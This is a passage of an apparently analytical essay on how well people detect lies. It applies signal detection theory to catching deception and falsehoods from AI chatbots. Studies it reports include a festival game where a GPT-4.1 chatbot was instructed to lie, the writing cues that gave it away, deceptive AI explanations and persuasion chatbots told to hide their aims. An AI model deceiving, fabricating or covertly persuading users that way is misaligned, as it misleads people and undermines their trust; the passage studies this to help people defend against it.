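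No honest player confessed in either experiment, but honest suspects under heavier pressure might. *Problems in expert deception detection and the risk of false confessions* (Vrij, Meissner and Kassin, 2015) criticises the case for expert lie detection partly because of this risk.

### Staged lies are a separate problem

Some critics argue that harmless lies told on request are a poor model of real ones. Graham associates this objection with the researchers Mark Frank and Thomas Feeley, Maureen O'Sullivan, and Judee Burgoon. Someone lying to avoid prison might be visibly frightened, in which case people would catch serious lies more often than laboratory rates suggest. Levine's own laboratory accepted part of this objection when it designed the trivia game.

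Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) argue in *Can Ordinary People Detect Deception After All?* that people register lies unconsciously, and that their judgments become more accurate when being fooled would be dangerous or when calling someone a liar would carry little social risk. Chatbot users meet the second condition, since they can doubt a chatbot without risking a friendship, but this would help them only if the text contained cues they could register unconsciously.

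If laboratory detection rates are low because the lies are staged, judges should find serious lies easier to spot from a recording alone. If the rates are low because judges lack evidence, serious lies should remain hard to spot that way, and even trivial lies should become easier once judges know the relevant facts. The trivia-game recordings favour the second explanation. The cheats had chosen to cheat and had reason to fear trouble, yet judges did no better than chance with one follow-up question and reached 70% with another. The lies were equally serious in both cases, and only the information in the answers changed. Defenders of the laboratory findings also cite other studies of serious lies in which accuracy stayed close to 50%.

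Text from an AI has no trembling voice or frightened face, so the objection that laboratory deception is staged would have to be that a model deceiving on instruction writes differently from one deceiving for a goal it has acquired. That is possible, and experiments such as *RogueAI*, in which the researchers assigned the deception, can't rule it out.

### How lies come out and how many come out

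Recall studies cover only lies that somebody discovered, so they are a poor guide to the catch rate. Suppose a group of people hear 1,000 lies, of which evidence exposes 49 and the liar's behaviour exposes one. The group has caught 5% of the lies, and a recall study would find that evidence exposed 98% of those caught. If evidence had exposed 882 lies and behaviour 18, the group would have caught 90%, but the recall study would still find that evidence exposed 98% of those caught.

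Participants in the diary study caught about one lie per person every four weeks, counting four students who wrote back that they had discovered none. Sánchez and colleagues compare this with research in which people tell one or two lies a day on average, and conclude that many lies go undetected. If the students heard lies at that rate, each heard 28 to 56 in four weeks and caught roughly 2% to 4% of them.

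This estimate is crude. A few prolific liars tell most lies, so the average may not apply to these students' friends and families. The students may have forgotten to report some discoveries, and some of the lies they reported may not have been lies. Many everyday lies are too trivial for anyone to investigate, and people might catch a larger share of serious ones. Still, the rate would have to be more than ten times higher to reach the laboratory's 47%, even though these students knew they were taking part in a study of lying. The diary study is good evidence that people catch lies in ways the laboratory excludes, but it is also the best evidence against treating the laboratory rate as a minimum.

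Better evidence raises the catch rate only if people look at it or come across it. Suppose again that 5% of deceptive messages make people suspicious. If suspicious people had useful background and matched Blair's judges, they would catch 75% of those messages instead of 47%. The share caught at the time would rise from about 2% to just under 4%. Later discoveries would then have to expose about 45% of the lies that people had missed at first for the overall catch rate to reach 47%. The claim that laboratory rates are too low therefore depends mostly on how often people come across evidence without looking for it. The experiments can't measure this, because the researcher finds the relevant facts and gives them to the judge.

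Even when the catch rate is high, deception can do a good deal of harm before evidence exposes it. In the diary study, 57% of the discovered lies went undetected for more than ten minutes, and 21% for two days or more. Late discoveries count towards the catch rate, but they may do little for the person who was deceived. Someone who learns after three months that a chatbot overstated the evidence for an anxiety supplement has caught the falsehood, but has gone three months without a better treatment.

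### What the user of an AI system has to work with

Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, recommends ignoring a speaker's manner, checking whatever details can be verified, and revising the judgment as more information arrives. This advice on judging people also applies fairly well to chatbots. Many of the details in a chatbot's answer take only minutes to check, whereas a friend's account of last Saturday may be impossible to verify. The user may also have a transcript to settle any later dispute about what the system said.

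Other ways of catching lies are less available to chatbot users. Third parties exposed more of the lies in Park's study than any other single source, but a conversation with a chatbot usually has no witnesses. A colleague might recognize a wrong answer, but only if the user shares it.

A chatbot's confession is unreliable too. Confessions worked well for the expert interviewers because only cheats confessed. But a model that training has made too agreeable may apologise for a correct answer when the user challenges it, so its admission proves little. If the probing effect extends to chatbots, asking "Are you sure?" could also leave the user more confident in the answer without making it more likely to be true.

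The user also doesn't usually know of a motive. A customer might discount a chatbot's praise for a shop's products because the shop has an obvious reason to promote them. There is no such motive to notice when a chatbot invents a reference.

Users can adapt the Strategic Use of Evidence technique by asking a system about a document they have already read. A wrong answer, whether from deception or an ordinary mistake, would be a reason to check the system's other work. A right answer would be weaker evidence, since the system might still mislead users about documents they haven't read.

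How much evidence and time help depends on the kind of falsehood. A search can expose a made-up quotation in seconds, but a missing caveat gives the user nothing to look up. To find an omission in the summary of a long report, the user may have to read the full report, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

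## The case that laboratory ability carries over while the catch rate shifts

On the third view, people who have only the message to go on are about equally bad at separating lies from truths everywhere, so their discrimination (d′) stays near 0.2. Outside the laboratory, the base rate of lies and the threshold for calling a message a lie change, so the same person could catch nearly half of the lies in an experiment and very few at home. The laboratory hit rate may therefore be the wrong number to carry over, though both previous arguments start from it and differ on whether it overestimates or underestimates the catch rate.

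### Whether real liars are easier to catch

This view fails if real liars give themselves away and laboratory liars don't. Graham discusses a version of this objection from the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker, who holds that listeners monitor speakers for signs of insincerity. Fricker compares the experiments to a brain in a vat that receives only false experiences. The brain's mistakes wouldn't show that ordinary people can't see. She thinks a fair test needs liars who act in bad faith, for their own gain, and fear being caught.

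Graham replies that Bond and DePaulo's review already included such liars, among them criminal suspects in police interviews. After adjusting for other differences between studies, Bond and DePaulo found that judges were 53.3% accurate with motivated senders and 53.4% accurate with unmotivated ones. In 20 studies that varied motivation directly, though, motivated lies were slightly easier to tell from truths, by 0.17 standard deviations. This effect is probably real, because comparisons within a study are better controlled, but it is less than half the size of the judges' small overall advantage over guessing.

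Motivation also made senders look less honest. Judges who saw only video believed 54% of the messages from unmotivated senders and 47% of those from motivated senders. Graham mentions Shakespeare's Desdemona, who was innocent but so afraid of being disbelieved that she looked guilty. If high stakes frighten honest people as well as liars, judges will become more suspicious without getting much better at telling the two apart.

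Hartwig and Bond (2014), in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, examined how much information lies contain rather than how well people judge them. They collected 144 samples of liars and truth-tellers in which researchers had used statistics to predict deception from two or more cues, such as what the person said, how they sounded or how nervous they seemed. The strength of the prediction, R, runs from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). It was 0.55 for highly motivated participants, 0.48 for moderately motivated ones and 0.54 for those with no special motivation. Results were also similar for students and non-students, and for emotional and unemotional statements, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

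Only 16 of the samples were highly motivated, so Hartwig and Bond could have missed a modest difference. Their results are also about how well formulas detect lies, not how well people do. They estimate that such formulas would classify about 68% of new messages correctly, but researchers build the formulas from many messages whose honesty they already know, which ordinary listeners don't have. The study is good evidence that realistic lies leave about as many traces as laboratory lies. It doesn't measure how well people use those traces, so Bond and DePaulo's comparisons are the better source for that.

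Discrimination varies somewhat. Bond and DePaulo estimate that accuracy has a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points between studies, after removing chance variation. In a setting one standard deviation above average, accuracy would be about 58% and d′ about 0.4, double the usual d′ but still poor. The share of messages that judges believed varied more, with a standard deviation of 8.1 points.

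### Levine's cheating experiments

Levine designed the trivia game to produce the kind of liar that critics wanted. According to the National Communication Association's account, the game had ten questions, most of them too hard for the players. One question was who discovered X-rays. The experimenter put a stack of banknotes in front of each player and took one note away for every miss.

According to Graham, someone came in partway through the game and told the experimenter about an emergency at home. The experimenter ran out, and the players heard three doors close. The partner, a confederate, then pointed out that the answers seemed to be in a folder in the room, but left the choice to the player. The experimenter came back and finished the game, and a different interviewer asked the player on camera whether there had been any cheating.

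In the first version, 96 of the 126 players didn't cheat, and all of them said so. Of the 30 who cheated, 12 confessed and 18 lied. Nobody had told those 18 to lie, and they had just cheated for money in what they believed was a federally funded study of teamwork. Their lies are much closer to the kind Fricker asks for. Still, only 14% of the players lied about cheating.

Seven of the honest players later agreed to record the false confessions. The 127 students watched 27 of the recordings, and the table converts their verdicts into signal detection terms.

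| What the speaker said | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I didn't cheat" | 53% | 44% | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| "I cheated" | 12% | 5% | 0.47 | 1.41 |

For denials, d′ is almost exactly Bond and DePaulo's average of 0.24. Giving the liars a real motive and something to fear did not make them noticeably easier to detect.

The confessions are more informative about the catch rate. In the same experiment, the same students caught a much smaller share of the lies when the speaker was confessing. They knew that some speakers were lying and had to give a verdict on each, so they cannot have been in the truth-default state. They apparently wanted far more evidence before doubting a confession, which people seldom have a motive to fake. The d′ for confessions is less reliable because it depends on a handful of false confessions that the speakers recorded on request.

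Levine has now run the game with about 500 people. Roughly a third cheated, and two-thirds of those denied it. Judges who only watch the interviews still get about 54% right. *NSF Truth and Lie Video Collection* describes a library of these recordings for academic research. Several of the later experiments reused recordings from the game, so their results are not fully independent.

Those later experiments suggest why people do so poorly. Some speakers come across as honest and others as shifty, and for most people this has little to do with whether they are lying. Levine could make judges very accurate by choosing speakers whose manner matched their honesty, and very inaccurate by choosing speakers whose manner was misleading. A few people, however, blush or laugh uncontrollably when they lie, and everyone catches them. Levine thinks these transparent liars are why average accuracy is slightly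 above 50%.

Graham adds that people who always get caught may learn not to lie, while those with an honest manner may learn they can get away with it. If so, the liars people meet in daily life are harder to detect than students randomly assigned to lie by a researcher.

### Whether the ability carries over to AI

A chatbot shows no physical signs of lying, such as blushing. If judges owe their small advantage to a few people whose lies are easy to spot, they might lose it altogether when they read text from an AI system.

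The *RogueAI* game offers one rough check. Its players picked the deceptive chatbot out of two in 56.6% of sessions. When someone has to choose between two options, the standard conversion is:

d′ = √2 × z(share correct) = 1.41 × 0.166 ≈ 0.23

This is close to the figure for human liars, but the similarity may be a coincidence. The players had a whole session of conversation, while Bond and DePaulo's judges typically had less than a minute of each message, so the players may have learned less from each answer. The chatbot had also been told to deceive. When a chatbot invents a reference, d′ from the text alone may be close to zero. Therefore 0.20 is a reasonable working assumption for deceptive AI but may be too high for ordinary errors.

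### What a low base rate does

The Park–Levine formula for how the base rate affects accuracy also holds when people talk to each other. In *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine, Clare and colleagues varied the share of lies in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 participants. The share of lies had a linear effect on accuracy in all three (average r = 0.61), both for people who took part in the conversation and for those who only watched.

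Lies are much rarer in conversation than in the standard experiment. Graham describes a diary study in which 77 students recorded about one lie for every three social interactions, and 70 other adults recorded about one for every five. An interaction contains many statements, so the share of statements that are lies must be much lower. When 632 people reported their lies over 91 days, lies made up 7% of their communication, and almost 90% of those lies were white lies.

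Suppose 5% of messages are lies and a judge performs at Bond and DePaulo's averages. The table shows the results for 2,000 messages.

| | Judge says "lie" | Judge says "truth" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 47 | 53 | 100 |
| Truths | 741 | 1,159 | 1,900 |

The judge is again 60% accurate, but only 47 of the 788 accusations, or 6%, are correct. Bond and DePaulo's judges saw equal numbers of lies and truths, and about 56% of their accusations were correct. The judge's ability hasn't changed, but there are now so many honest messages that false accusations far outnumber correct ones.

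The hit rate in this example is still 47%, but a low base rate reduces the catch rate indirectly by making suspicion unrewarding. Someone who was wrong in 94% of their accusations would soon lose friends, and a chatbot user who checked 39% of all good answers would lose much of the time the chatbot was supposed to save. Most people in either position would become slower to doubt.

Base rates also differ between sources. Serota and Levine (2014) point out that the chance of judging someone correctly changes when the speaker is a prolific liar. The same applies to AI systems. If a system misled people in 30% of its answers on some subject, about a third of the judge's accusations would be correct, and suspicion would be much more worthwhile. Few users know how often a given system misleads people on the subject they're asking about, so they can't easily adjust their threshold to match.

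### What a high threshold does

Suppose that people outside the laboratory are only willing to doubt 5% of honest messages, instead of 39%. If their discrimination is still 0.20, then:

z(hit rate) = z(0.05) + 0.20 = −1.64 + 0.20 = −1.44

This corresponds to catching about 7% of lies at the time they are told, down from 47%, although the person is exactly as good at separating lies from truths as before. The drop doesn't require a truth-default state either, since the person could be assessing the honesty of every message.

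Being more cautious doesn't make the person's suspicions much more reliable. They would now doubt 95 truths and 7 lies out of 2,000 messages, so only about 7% of their suspicions would be correct. But their overall accuracy would rise to 91%.

They would do even better by never accusing anyone. In signal detection theory, if both kinds of mistake are equally bad and there are 19 truths for every lie, a judge should say "lie" only when the impression is at least 19 times as likely to come from a lie as from a truth. With a d′ of 0.20, impressions of lies and truths overlap so much that one this strong would be almost 15 standard deviations from the midpoint between the two distributions, so in practice it would never occur. A rational judge with this little ability would therefore believe everything, just as Levine expects of someone in the truth-default state.

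The best threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss a lie than to doubt a truth. If missing a lie were 19 times as bad, the judge should move the threshold back to the midpoint, and would then catch 54% of the lies and doubt 46% of the truths. This might be sensible for a dangerous decision, but not for routine questions, such as those about recipes.

The 7% figure also assumes that impressions follow two bell curves, and Levine's explanation of the 54% gives some reason to doubt this. Suppose instead that about 13% of liars are completely transparent and that judges can't distinguish the rest from truth-tellers at all. This also produces a hit rate of 47% and a false alarm rate of 39%. But a stricter judge who doubted only 5% of honest messages would still catch the transparent liars, so the hit rate would be about 17%, not 7%. Laboratory averages can't show which model is right.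 For AI text the lower figure seems more plausible, because text has no obvious equivalent of blushing.

Evidence affects the catch rate more than the threshold does. When Blair's judges received background facts, their d′ was about 1.3. At that d′, someone who doubted only 5% of honest messages would still catch more than a third of the lies. The third view is only that people's ability to judge a message on its own stays the same, so it is compatible with the finding that people usually discover lies through evidence.

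The diary study also gives an outside check on these figures, because its participants were the liars. When they looked back on their lies after a week, about 23% of the students and 15% of the other adults said that the lie had been discovered. Both figures are well below 47%, even though they include later discoveries and so should be higher than a rate for immediate detection. However, they leave out anyone who noticed the lie and kept quiet, which must be common with white lies.

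### Street's adaptive account

Street (2015), in *ALIED*, short for Adaptive Lie Detector, proposes that people adjust to whatever information they have, which could explain why a threshold moves. Some of this information concerns the particular statement, such as a confession or the amount of detail. The rest is general knowledge about the situation, such as that most people are honest or that salespeople often exaggerate. People use the clues in a statement when those clues are strong, and otherwise fall back on what usually happens in that situation.

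On this account, truth bias is an informed guess. People in experiments believe more than half of what they hear because the clues are weak and most people they have met were honest. If they expected lies, the same process would bias them towards disbelief, as seems to happen with police officers. Street therefore rejects the idea that people believe others by default.

In a study by Street and a colleague, judges who had to choose between "truth" and "lie" showed the usual bias towards truth, while judges who could also answer "unsure" showed less of it, as one would expect if many "truth" answers were guesses. In another experiment, with suspicious participants, those under heavy mental load made slightly more "lie" judgments than the others, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. If people believed automatically and had to work to disbelieve, the load should have made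 them more trusting.

The account also implies that people should do well when they have a very good clue. In the clock experiment in *Overlooking the Obvious*, Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013) gave judges such a clue, the speaker's incentive, but the judges were less accurate when they also saw the speaker. This result is awkward for a theory of adaptive judgment. Street accepts that people do not always rely on their best evidence, but he replies that the incentive and the behaviour are both clues about the particular statement, and that his account does not cover how people combine several such clues.

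Making people suspicious often weakens their truth bias without reversing it, which is also a problem for Street's account. Street suggests that they combine the warning with their long experience of honest people. This is plausible, but it makes the account harder to test unless researchers can say in advance how much weight each should get.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Counting missed lies won't settle whether people have a high threshold or a truth default. With a high threshold, people who doubt 5% of honest messages catch about 7% of lies. With a truth default, suppose people think about honesty for only 13% of messages, chosen at random, and judge those as people do in the laboratory. They will again doubt 5% of honest messages, and will catch 6% of lies. No realistic field study could reliably detect a difference of one percentage point.

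Street proposes a test using the Park–Levine model. If people expect honesty, accuracy should fall as lies become more common, as it does in Levine's experiments. If they expect lies, Street predicts that accuracy will rise instead. For example, judges who were right about 47% of truths and 61% of lies would be 48% accurate when 5% of messages were lies and 60% accurate when 95% were. Street takes truth-default theory to predict that accuracy will fall as lies become more common, whatever people expect.

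A reversal would be strong evidence against a bias that people can't switch off, but Levine could explain it by counting an expectation of lies as a trigger. Street objects that Levine's list of triggers is open-ended, so almost anything that leads to a "lie" judgment can qualify. The objection is fair, and it means that telling people in an experiment to expect lies is a poor way to decide between the two theories.

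Experiments that never mention honesty would be more useful. Researchers could have people work with a source that gradually becomes less reliable, and record how often each person checks the source's answers. If people continually adjust a threshold, each person should check steadily more often as the bad answers accumulate. If they are in a truth-default state, each person should keep checking at the same rate until something triggers suspicion, and then check much more often. The researchers would have to look at individuals, because an average over many people who became suspicious at different times would also rise smoothly.

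Clare's finding that people seldom mention honesty unprompted supports the default, but a quick judgment that leaves no memorable thought would produce the same result. A delayed version of the base-rate experiment could help distinguish these explanations. Researchers could tell one group that an AI system misleads people in 5% of its answers and another that it does so in 30%, wait a week, and then give both groups an unrelated task that involves using the system. If Street is right, the group told 30% should check more of the answers from the start. If Levine is right, people in both groups may remember the figure when asked but not think of it while working.

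## Does a warning help people catch AI-made falsehoods?

A warning could raise the hit rate by making people more willing to call something false or by making them better at telling false material from honest material. To distinguish these effects, researchers need some participants who get no warning and some honest material that participants might doubt by mistake, but few experiments on AI have both.

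### What warned players achieved in *RogueAI*

The rules of *RogueAI* gave players a very clear warning that exactly one of its two chatbots might deceive them. Candussio and colleagues ran the game for three days on a shared computer at an Italian science festival. Each visitor read a short case file, typed up to four questions to each chatbot, and then had to choose one to shut off. In one case, somebody had sent an offensive message from a festival's email account, and the suspects were the two chatbots that handled the festival's communications. Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and neither saw the other's conversation. The guilty chatbot was allowed but not required to lie, so no single trick question could expose it.

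Visitors began 467 games and finished 415. They shut off the guilty chatbot in 235 of the finished games, or 56.6%. They did best in the email case (59.9%) and worst in a case where a villain impersonated a superhero (46.7%), but differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

The players' d′ of about 0.23 is close to the average for people judging human liars, but it is imprecise. With 415 games, sampling error alone means the true d′ could be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.41, even if nobody played twice.

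The players' questions did little to help them. Those who used all eight scored 56.4%, no better than average. In 37.1% of games the player accused a chatbot outright, and these players won 50.6% of the time, against 60.2% for the rest. Players who asked about specific facts, such as times or access logs, also did slightly worse than those who didn't. Both differences are small enough to be chance, but neither tactic showed any sign of working. An accusation lets a chatbot respond with a convincing denial. Questions about facts are useful when the questioner can check the answers, which these players couldn't do.

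The guilty chatbot's writing did contain clues. It asked the player questions in return three times as often as the honest chatbot, and it hedged in 29.8% of its answers, compared with 16.6% for the honest one. Candussio and colleagues combined these two habits with answer length and the use of ellipses in a statistical formula, which identified the guilty chatbot in 75.6% of games. Choosing the chatbot that wrote fewer words would have been right in 60.8% of games.

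A score of 75.6% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.98, four times what the players achieved, so the players missed a good deal of the available information. The formula had an advantage, though, because the researchers fitted it to games in which they knew the answer, while the players had to guess what a lying chatbot might sound like. The traces also come from one model playing three parts in Italian. A player who learned to distrust chatbots that ask questions would do badly against a model that lies in confident statements.

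The *RogueAI* pilot had no unwarned group, so it can't show what effect the warning had. Each player also had to accuse exactly one of two chatbots, so the pilot tested only whether players could tell the two apart, not how readily they would suspect one. A player who would never have suspected either chatbot still had a 50% chance of winning.

### Deepfakes with and without a warning

Researchers have compared warned and unwarned people more directly using deepfakes, which are videos made or altered with AI to look like real footage. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) divided 1,080 people in the UK into three groups. Everyone watched an interview with the actor Tom Cruise and then five more clips of him. One group saw only genuine clips, while for another the fourth clip was a high-quality deepfake by a visual effects artist, which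 the researchers didn't mention. When both groups were then asked whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary, 32.9% of those who had seen the deepfake said yes, compared with 34.1% of those who had not.

The third group saw the same clips as the second, but the researchers first explained what deepfakes are and said that at least one of the five clips was a deepfake. When asked afterwards which clips were fake, only 21.6% of these viewers picked the deepfake and no other clip.

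These figures don't show that the warning made people worse at detection, because the 32.9% of unwarned viewers who noticed something and the 21.6% of warned viewers who succeeded were measured differently. The first figure counts anyone who found anything odd in any clip, and the clip they named most often was genuine. Warned viewers succeeded only if they classified all five clips correctly, so someone who picked the deepfake and one genuine clip counted as a failure. Since 45% of warned viewers picked more than one clip, the share who picked the deepfake could be anywhere from 22%, if none of that 45% included it, to about 67%, if all of them did.

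A better comparison for each group is how it would have responded if it could not detect the deepfake at all. Unwarned viewers who saw the deepfake were no more likely to report something odd than those who saw only genuine clips, and the statistical uncertainty allows for an increase of at most about six percentage points. Among warned viewers who picked a single clip, 39.3% chose the deepfake, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Warned viewers could therefore detect the deepfake to some extent, while unwarned viewers showed little sign of doing so. The warning also led to many false accusations, since all of the 78.4% who failed had accused at least one genuine clip.

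Lewis and colleagues found a similar pattern among unwarned viewers who already knew about deepfakes. These viewers were 11.6 percentage points more likely to report something odd, but they weren't clearly more likely to do so when there was a deepfake to notice. Knowing about deepfakes seems to have made them more willing to report oddities without making them better at telling deepfakes from real videos.

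A closer comparison is *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (2024), in which Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues reported five experiments with 2,215 participants. Most of the material was real and fabricated speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden. In four of the experiments, the researchers asked participants directly about authenticity. In one of these, the second experiment, 302 people each watched 20 videos and said whether each speech was fabricated. They correctly identified 86% of the real Trump and Biden videos, 83% of the deepfakes voiced by an actor, and 72% of those voiced by a speech synthesiser.

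These rates are far above the usual 54% for human lies. The viewers knew both presidents' faces and voices well, and the fakes had faults that people could see or hear. Participants in the first experiment were 57% accurate when they had only a transcript.

Groh and colleagues removed the warning in their fifth experiment. They told 200 people that they would see the kind of material found on social media, showed them ten speeches as text, audio or video, and asked after each one only what came to mind. Three of the researchers then marked the answers that expressed suspicion that the speech was fabricated. The table compares the full videos in this experiment with those in the second, using the deepfakes with synthetic voices in both cases.

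| What the researchers asked | Deepfakes called or suspected fake | Real videos called or suspected fake | d′ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the speech was fabricated | 72% | 14% | 1.66 | 0.25 |
| What came to mind | 32% | 6% | 1.10 | 1.01 |

Without a prompt, people voiced suspicion of fewer than half as many deepfakes, but also of fewer than half as many real videos. Their threshold for voicing suspicion was much higher. If only the threshold had changed and discrimination (d′) had stayed at 1.66, unprompted viewers would have suspected 54% of the deepfakes. On these figures, the higher threshold explains a little under half of the drop from 72% to 32%, but it may explain more. In the third experiment, which used the same set of speeches as the fifth, prompted viewers were 74% accurate on video, for a d′ of about 1.3. With that d′, the higher threshold alone would lower the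 hit rate to about 39%.

The remaining gap could come from how the researchers measured suspicion. People don't write down every doubt. If participants recorded only half of their doubts, the true rates would be about 65% and 12%, close to the prompted rates. On the other hand, participants had to spend at least 30 seconds on each item and write at least 50 characters about it, which is more attention than most videos get online. Half of the speeches were fabricated, so an early fake could make a viewer more suspicious of later ones.

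A rate of 32% is much higher than any Clare found with human speakers, where people mentioned honesty after fewer than 5% of answers unless someone had asked them about it. This is probably because a mouth moving out of time with the words makes people suspicious. The claim that people rarely consider deception unprompted therefore depends on how noticeable the signs of deception are, and it holds much less well for a flawed video than for a plausible sentence.

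The prompt also did not make viewers' suspicions more reliable. If 5% of videos were deepfakes, about 22% of unprompted viewers' suspicions would be correct, compared with about 21% of prompted viewers' suspicions. Prompted viewers would catch more than twice as many deepfakes, but would also wrongly suspect more than twice as many real videos.

Another part of the fifth experiment had a similar result. Every participant saw one very obvious deepfake, in which a man's face and glasses transform on screen, and the researchers randomly placed it at the start or the end. People who saw it first were 7.4 percentage points more likely to suspect the fabricated speeches and 6.3 points more likely to suspect the real ones, though the first increase narrowly missed statistical significance. Seeing what AI can fake seems to have made people more doubtful in general.

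Groh and colleagues also tested whether people adjust to how common fakes are. In the third experiment, 1,006 participants judged 20 speeches each, of which either 20% or 80% were fabricated, without being told which. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups. However, people who saw mostly fakes were less likely to call a speech fake, so they were 7.2 percentage points more accurate on real speeches and 5.8 points less accurate on fabricated ones. The researchers suggest that people don't expect fakes to be so common and therefore hesitate to call speeches fake. If so, a high rate of fakes won't by itself make people more suspicious. But participants got no feedback on their answers, so they had no reliable way to learn the rate.

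Both deepfake studies used technology that is now outdated. Fake speeches with synthetic voices were already harder to spot than those voiced by actors, and better video and sound would presumably make it even harder to tell fake speeches from real ones. Such improvements should have less influence on how a warning shifts people's threshold for calling a speech fake.

### Warnings about false answers

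A chatbot's false answer has no visual or vocal flaws to give it away. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested whether a warning helps people catch such answers. They had GPT-3.5, a current model at the time, write three answers to each of a set of general-topic questions: a correct one, one with a subtle fabrication, and one with a glaring fabrication. For a question about Napoleon's height, the correct answer gave it as about 5 feet 6½ inches, only slightly below average for the time. The subtle version made him 5 feet 4 and notably short, and the glaring version made him a giant of 7 feet 2.

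The researchers showed 419 people 18 answers each, six of each kind, and asked them to rate each answer's accuracy. About half saw a tag beside every answer: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." The table shows how often participants rated answers as inaccurate. A participant who was unsure about an answer counts as not having rated it inaccurate.

| Kind of answer | Rated inaccurate without the tag | Rated inaccurate with the tag | d′ without the tag | d′ with the tag |
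|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.6% | 8.0% | | |
| Subtle fabrication | 25.3% | 31.8% | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Glaring fabrication | 48.4% | 57.4% | 1.32 | 1.59 |

This tag did help participants tell false answers from correct ones. If it had only lowered their threshold for rejecting an answer enough to produce these hit rates, they would have rejected 12% or 13% of the correct answers, but they rejected 8%. The tag may have led people to compare the answers with what they already knew. Most people can work out that Napoleon was not over seven feet tall if they stop to think. The same tag would probably help less with an answer on a subject the reader knows nothing about.

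The warning tag improved detection only modestly. People who saw it still missed about two-thirds of the subtle fabrications and more than two-fifths of the glaring ones. The tag led people to dislike the fabricated answers more often, but they were no less likely to "like" or share them.

The comparison probably understates the effect of a warning in ordinary use, because the warning only reminded people who were already judging accuracy that the texts might contain errors. According to their ethics statement, Nahar and colleagues had told all participants that the texts were machine-generated and could include hallucinations, and they asked everyone to rate accuracy.

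Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, show that people can be fooled even when they are thinking about truth. Each of 589 participants rated 20 trivia statements or news headlines from "definitely false" to "definitely true", received feedback from an AI system, and could then change the rating. The feedback was sometimes honest and sometimes deceptive. Some participants received only a label, true or false, while others also received an explanation. The researchers illustrate the danger with the example of a chatbot that defends the claim that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis by naming two real manufacturing processes and wrongly blaming them for large emissions.

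Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than wrong labels or honest explanations did. Honest explanations may have changed beliefs less partly because they often confirm views that are already right. Explanations whose logic didn't support their conclusion were less convincing, but being more reflective or less trusting of AI did not reliably protect people.

The experiment varied the type of feedback and whether it was honest, but not whether participants were warned, so it can't show how much a warning would help. It does show that asking people to judge truth, as the standard deception experiment does, gives limited protection when a falsehood comes with a good argument. Participants had to consider whether each statement was true before the AI system gave its view, and could reconsider immediately afterwards.

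### Warnings about an AI system with an agenda

An AI system can also mislead people by giving them only one side of an argument. In *RogueAI*, people had a guilty chatbot to identify, but a one-sided argument may contain no single false statement to catch. Researchers therefore usually measure how much people's opinions change and whether a warning reduces that change. This is only indirect evidence about detection, because a person can notice that an argument is one-sided and still be persuaded by it.

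*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment with an AI writing assistant, in which 1,506 people wrote a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had help from a language model that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The model affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

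Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, and colleagues followed this up in 2026 with two experiments that included warnings and involved more than 2,500 people. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes how participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal, while a biased assistant offered to complete their sentences. On a five-point scale, their views ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's than those of people who wrote without it. This included people who accepted none of its suggestions. About three-quarters of those with the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, so at most about a quarter recognised the bias even when asked.

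A disclaimer like the ones on commercial chatbots did not reduce the effect. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, Naaman says the researchers also told some people about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards, and that nothing helped.

Warnings have worked much better against chatbots that argue. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot that tried to change their minds. One study used GPT-4.1 to discuss housing policy, and the other used Grok 4.5 to discuss one of 15 topics. Some participants first read a short warning that chatbots can make honest mistakes, but that people can also instruct them to persuade or manipulate, in which case they may give only one side. Without the warning, opinions moved by about 8 points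 on a 100-point scale. The warning reduced this shift by 48%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. In the second study, some people were also told which side the chatbot would take, but this made no detectable difference.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) found an effect of about the same size with 1,500 people in the UK. The chatbot, which ran on a GPT-5.6 model, argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign and had instructions to hide its aim. Opinions moved 12.6 points with no notice, 13.1 points with a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated, and only 6.3 points when the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions. The label on its own did not help because at least 98% of participants in every group already knew they were talking to an AI.

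People who had read the instructions also rated the conversation as more manipulative, by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale, and reported arguing back more in their heads. These responses are the closest measure of detection in these persuasion studies. The same chatbot pursued the same hidden aim in every group, so people who hadn't read the instructions must have missed or excused some of what the others saw.

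Neither persuasion study included a chatbot that tried to give a balanced account, so we can't tell whether the warnings made people better at resisting one-sided arguments or just harder to persuade of anything. Orchinik and Rand note that general trust in AI hardly changed, which they take as a sign that their warning was at least partly targeted. But people who had just read that a chatbot might be manipulating them could resist even a balanced one on housing policy while trusting AI in general as much as before. A fair test would give both warned and unwarned people balanced and one-sided chatbots.

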